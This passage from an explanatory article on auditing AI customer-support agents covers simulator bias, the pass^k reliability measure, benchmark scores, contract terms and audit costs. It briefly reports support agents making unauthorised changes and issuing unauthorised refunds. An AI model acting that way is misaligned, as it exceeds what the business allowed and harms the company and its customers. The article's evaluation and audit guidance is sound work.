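In a live test, a model that Nubank had chosen this way raised the self-service rate by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. The self-service rate counts customers who finished without asking for staff, so it has the same weakness as containment. In the earlier simulations, the same model had failed 35% of the checks on retrieving information, compared with 2% for the model it replaced. Alcobaça and colleagues say later changes to the model's instructions reduced those failures,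 but they don't say by how much.

Simulated customers also tend to be too cooperative, a fault that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". Other flaws can make a support agent look worse than it is. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), one model's rate of unauthorised changes fell from 32.0% to 10.4% once a fault in the simulated customer no longer affected the measurement. A company should therefore use the same simulator for every version it compares.

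Tests should include tool failures and customers who leave out necessary information. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely models followed a company's procedures. With the whole procedure in its instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.87 out of 1 when everything worked, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when the customer left out necessary information. Giving the model one step at a time raised the last two scores to 0.86 and 0.53. GPT-4o is an old model, but a test in which every tool works and every customer gives the necessary information would still be too easy.

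### Repeat every test

A support agent can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks.

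Suppose a support agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at every task. Its average success rate is 80%, but its pass^4 is C(8, 4) ÷ C(10, 4) = 70 ÷ 210, or 33%. Another agent succeeds in all 10 attempts at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. It has the same average, but its pass^4 is 80%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because staff can take over the tasks it always fails.

The similar-looking measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It is useful in programming, where someone can run several attempts and keep the one that works, but a customer asking for a refund usually gets only one attempt.

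The tests by Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each task:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differed by only 9 points on average success but by 30 points on reliability. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but often failed at tasks it could do. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks and 50% at travel bookings, so a hotel can't rely on results from retail.

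*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), published in March, tests bank support with 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents. The best model at the time succeeded in 25.5% of single attempts, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. By December, Qwen3.8 Max had already doubled the best score to 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind, a gap of less than one task out of 97. Even the best model still fails almost half of these tasks, though they are harder than most of what a shop's customers ask.

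Benchmarks also contain mistakes. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. A company that writes its own tests should have experienced staff try them first.

The company should also decide what result is good enough before it runs the audit, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, since a manager who has already seen the score may be tempted to lower the standard. The same guidance keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. A support agent's good marks for tone shouldn't make up for unauthorised refunds.

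### Put the audit in the contract

A company that starts planning its audit after signing the contract may find that the vendor holds the evidence. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to work out how they would check the vendor's work before they sign, then ask for the rights they need. These terms matter most:

- **Raw logs.** The company can export every conversation, with the actions the support agent took, the documents it used and the version of the model. Mayer Brown recommends requiring records in a structured, legible form.
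- **Frozen definitions.** The contract sets out what counts as a resolution, and a change to the vendor's help page doesn't change the bill. If the vendor introduces a new formula, it also keeps reporting the old one.
- **Refunds for disproved resolutions.** The company gets its money back if the answer was wrong, the promised action never took place or the customer returned about the same issue through any channel.
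- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces model updates in advance, so that the company can repeat its tests. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025), from another law firm, suggests that vendors could also have to step in when a support agent's behaviour drifts.
- **Freedom to run experiments.** A minimum number of paid resolutions shouldn't penalise the company for sending a random share of contacts to staff.

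Agreeing on how to define an outcome can be hard. WJLTA's *Software’s Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents* (2025), on a law journal's blog, cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47% of business buyers struggled to define measurable outcomes. Another 24% said outcomes often depend on things the vendor doesn't control.

Mayer Brown also suggests performance targets, such as complaints about fewer than 1% of the support agent's actions. A target based on a random sample of those actions would also cover customers who don't complain because they believe a wrong answer.

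The company can base refunds on the sample instead of disputing each charge. At $0.99 per contained conversation, the larger retailer pays $594,000 a year. The sample suggests that 37% to 47% of those conversations were not solved cases, so it paid between about $219,000 and $277,000 for them. The contract could let the company claim the lower amount, which protects the vendor from an unlucky sample. The vendor should be able to read the same 400 conversations and exclude cases the company caused, for example with an out-of-date article. The vendor may well ask for a higher price in return for these terms.

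### Cost and privacy

Reading a conversation and checking the records might take ten minutes. At $35 an hour, auditing 400 conversations would cost about $2,300, or 0.4% of the larger retailer's annual bill. The smaller retailer pays about $31,000 a year, so the same audit would cost 7.5% of its bill. The smaller retailer could instead audit 100 conversations for less than $600 and accept a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

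Sending customers to staff costs much more. Handling 14,000 contacts at eight minutes each would take almost 1,900 staff hours and cost about $65,000, although a third of those customers would probably have reached staff anyway. The expense may be worthwhile before a company cuts jobs or signs a large contract, but few companies need to run this check all the time. A support agent that only gives out opening hours may not need it.

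Privacy is a more serious objection. Support conversations can contain bank details, addresses and medical information, and linking chat, email, phone and billing records gives whoever holds them a fuller picture of each customer. Companies can't avoid this risk entirely, and under UK guidance, someone should read the support agent's conversations regularly.

Companies can limit how much customer data anyone sees during an audit. Linking a customer's contacts requires only a customer identifier, the channel and the time, so the text of the conversations can stay where it is until someone needs to read a sampled case. Replacing email addresses with codes also helps, although a company that can reverse the codes still holds personal data. Nubank logs every action its support agent takes, but according to Gupta and colleagues, the bank masks fields, strictly controls access and limits how long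 it keeps the logs.

Deleting conversations after 30 days protects customers from a leak, but it can also erase evidence they need for a claim. Air Canada didn't admit its chatbot's mistake until 89 days after the chat, and only after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. A customer without a screenshot would depend on the company's copy. A company could delete most transcripts early and keep those that mention a refund or another promise until the time for a claim has passed.
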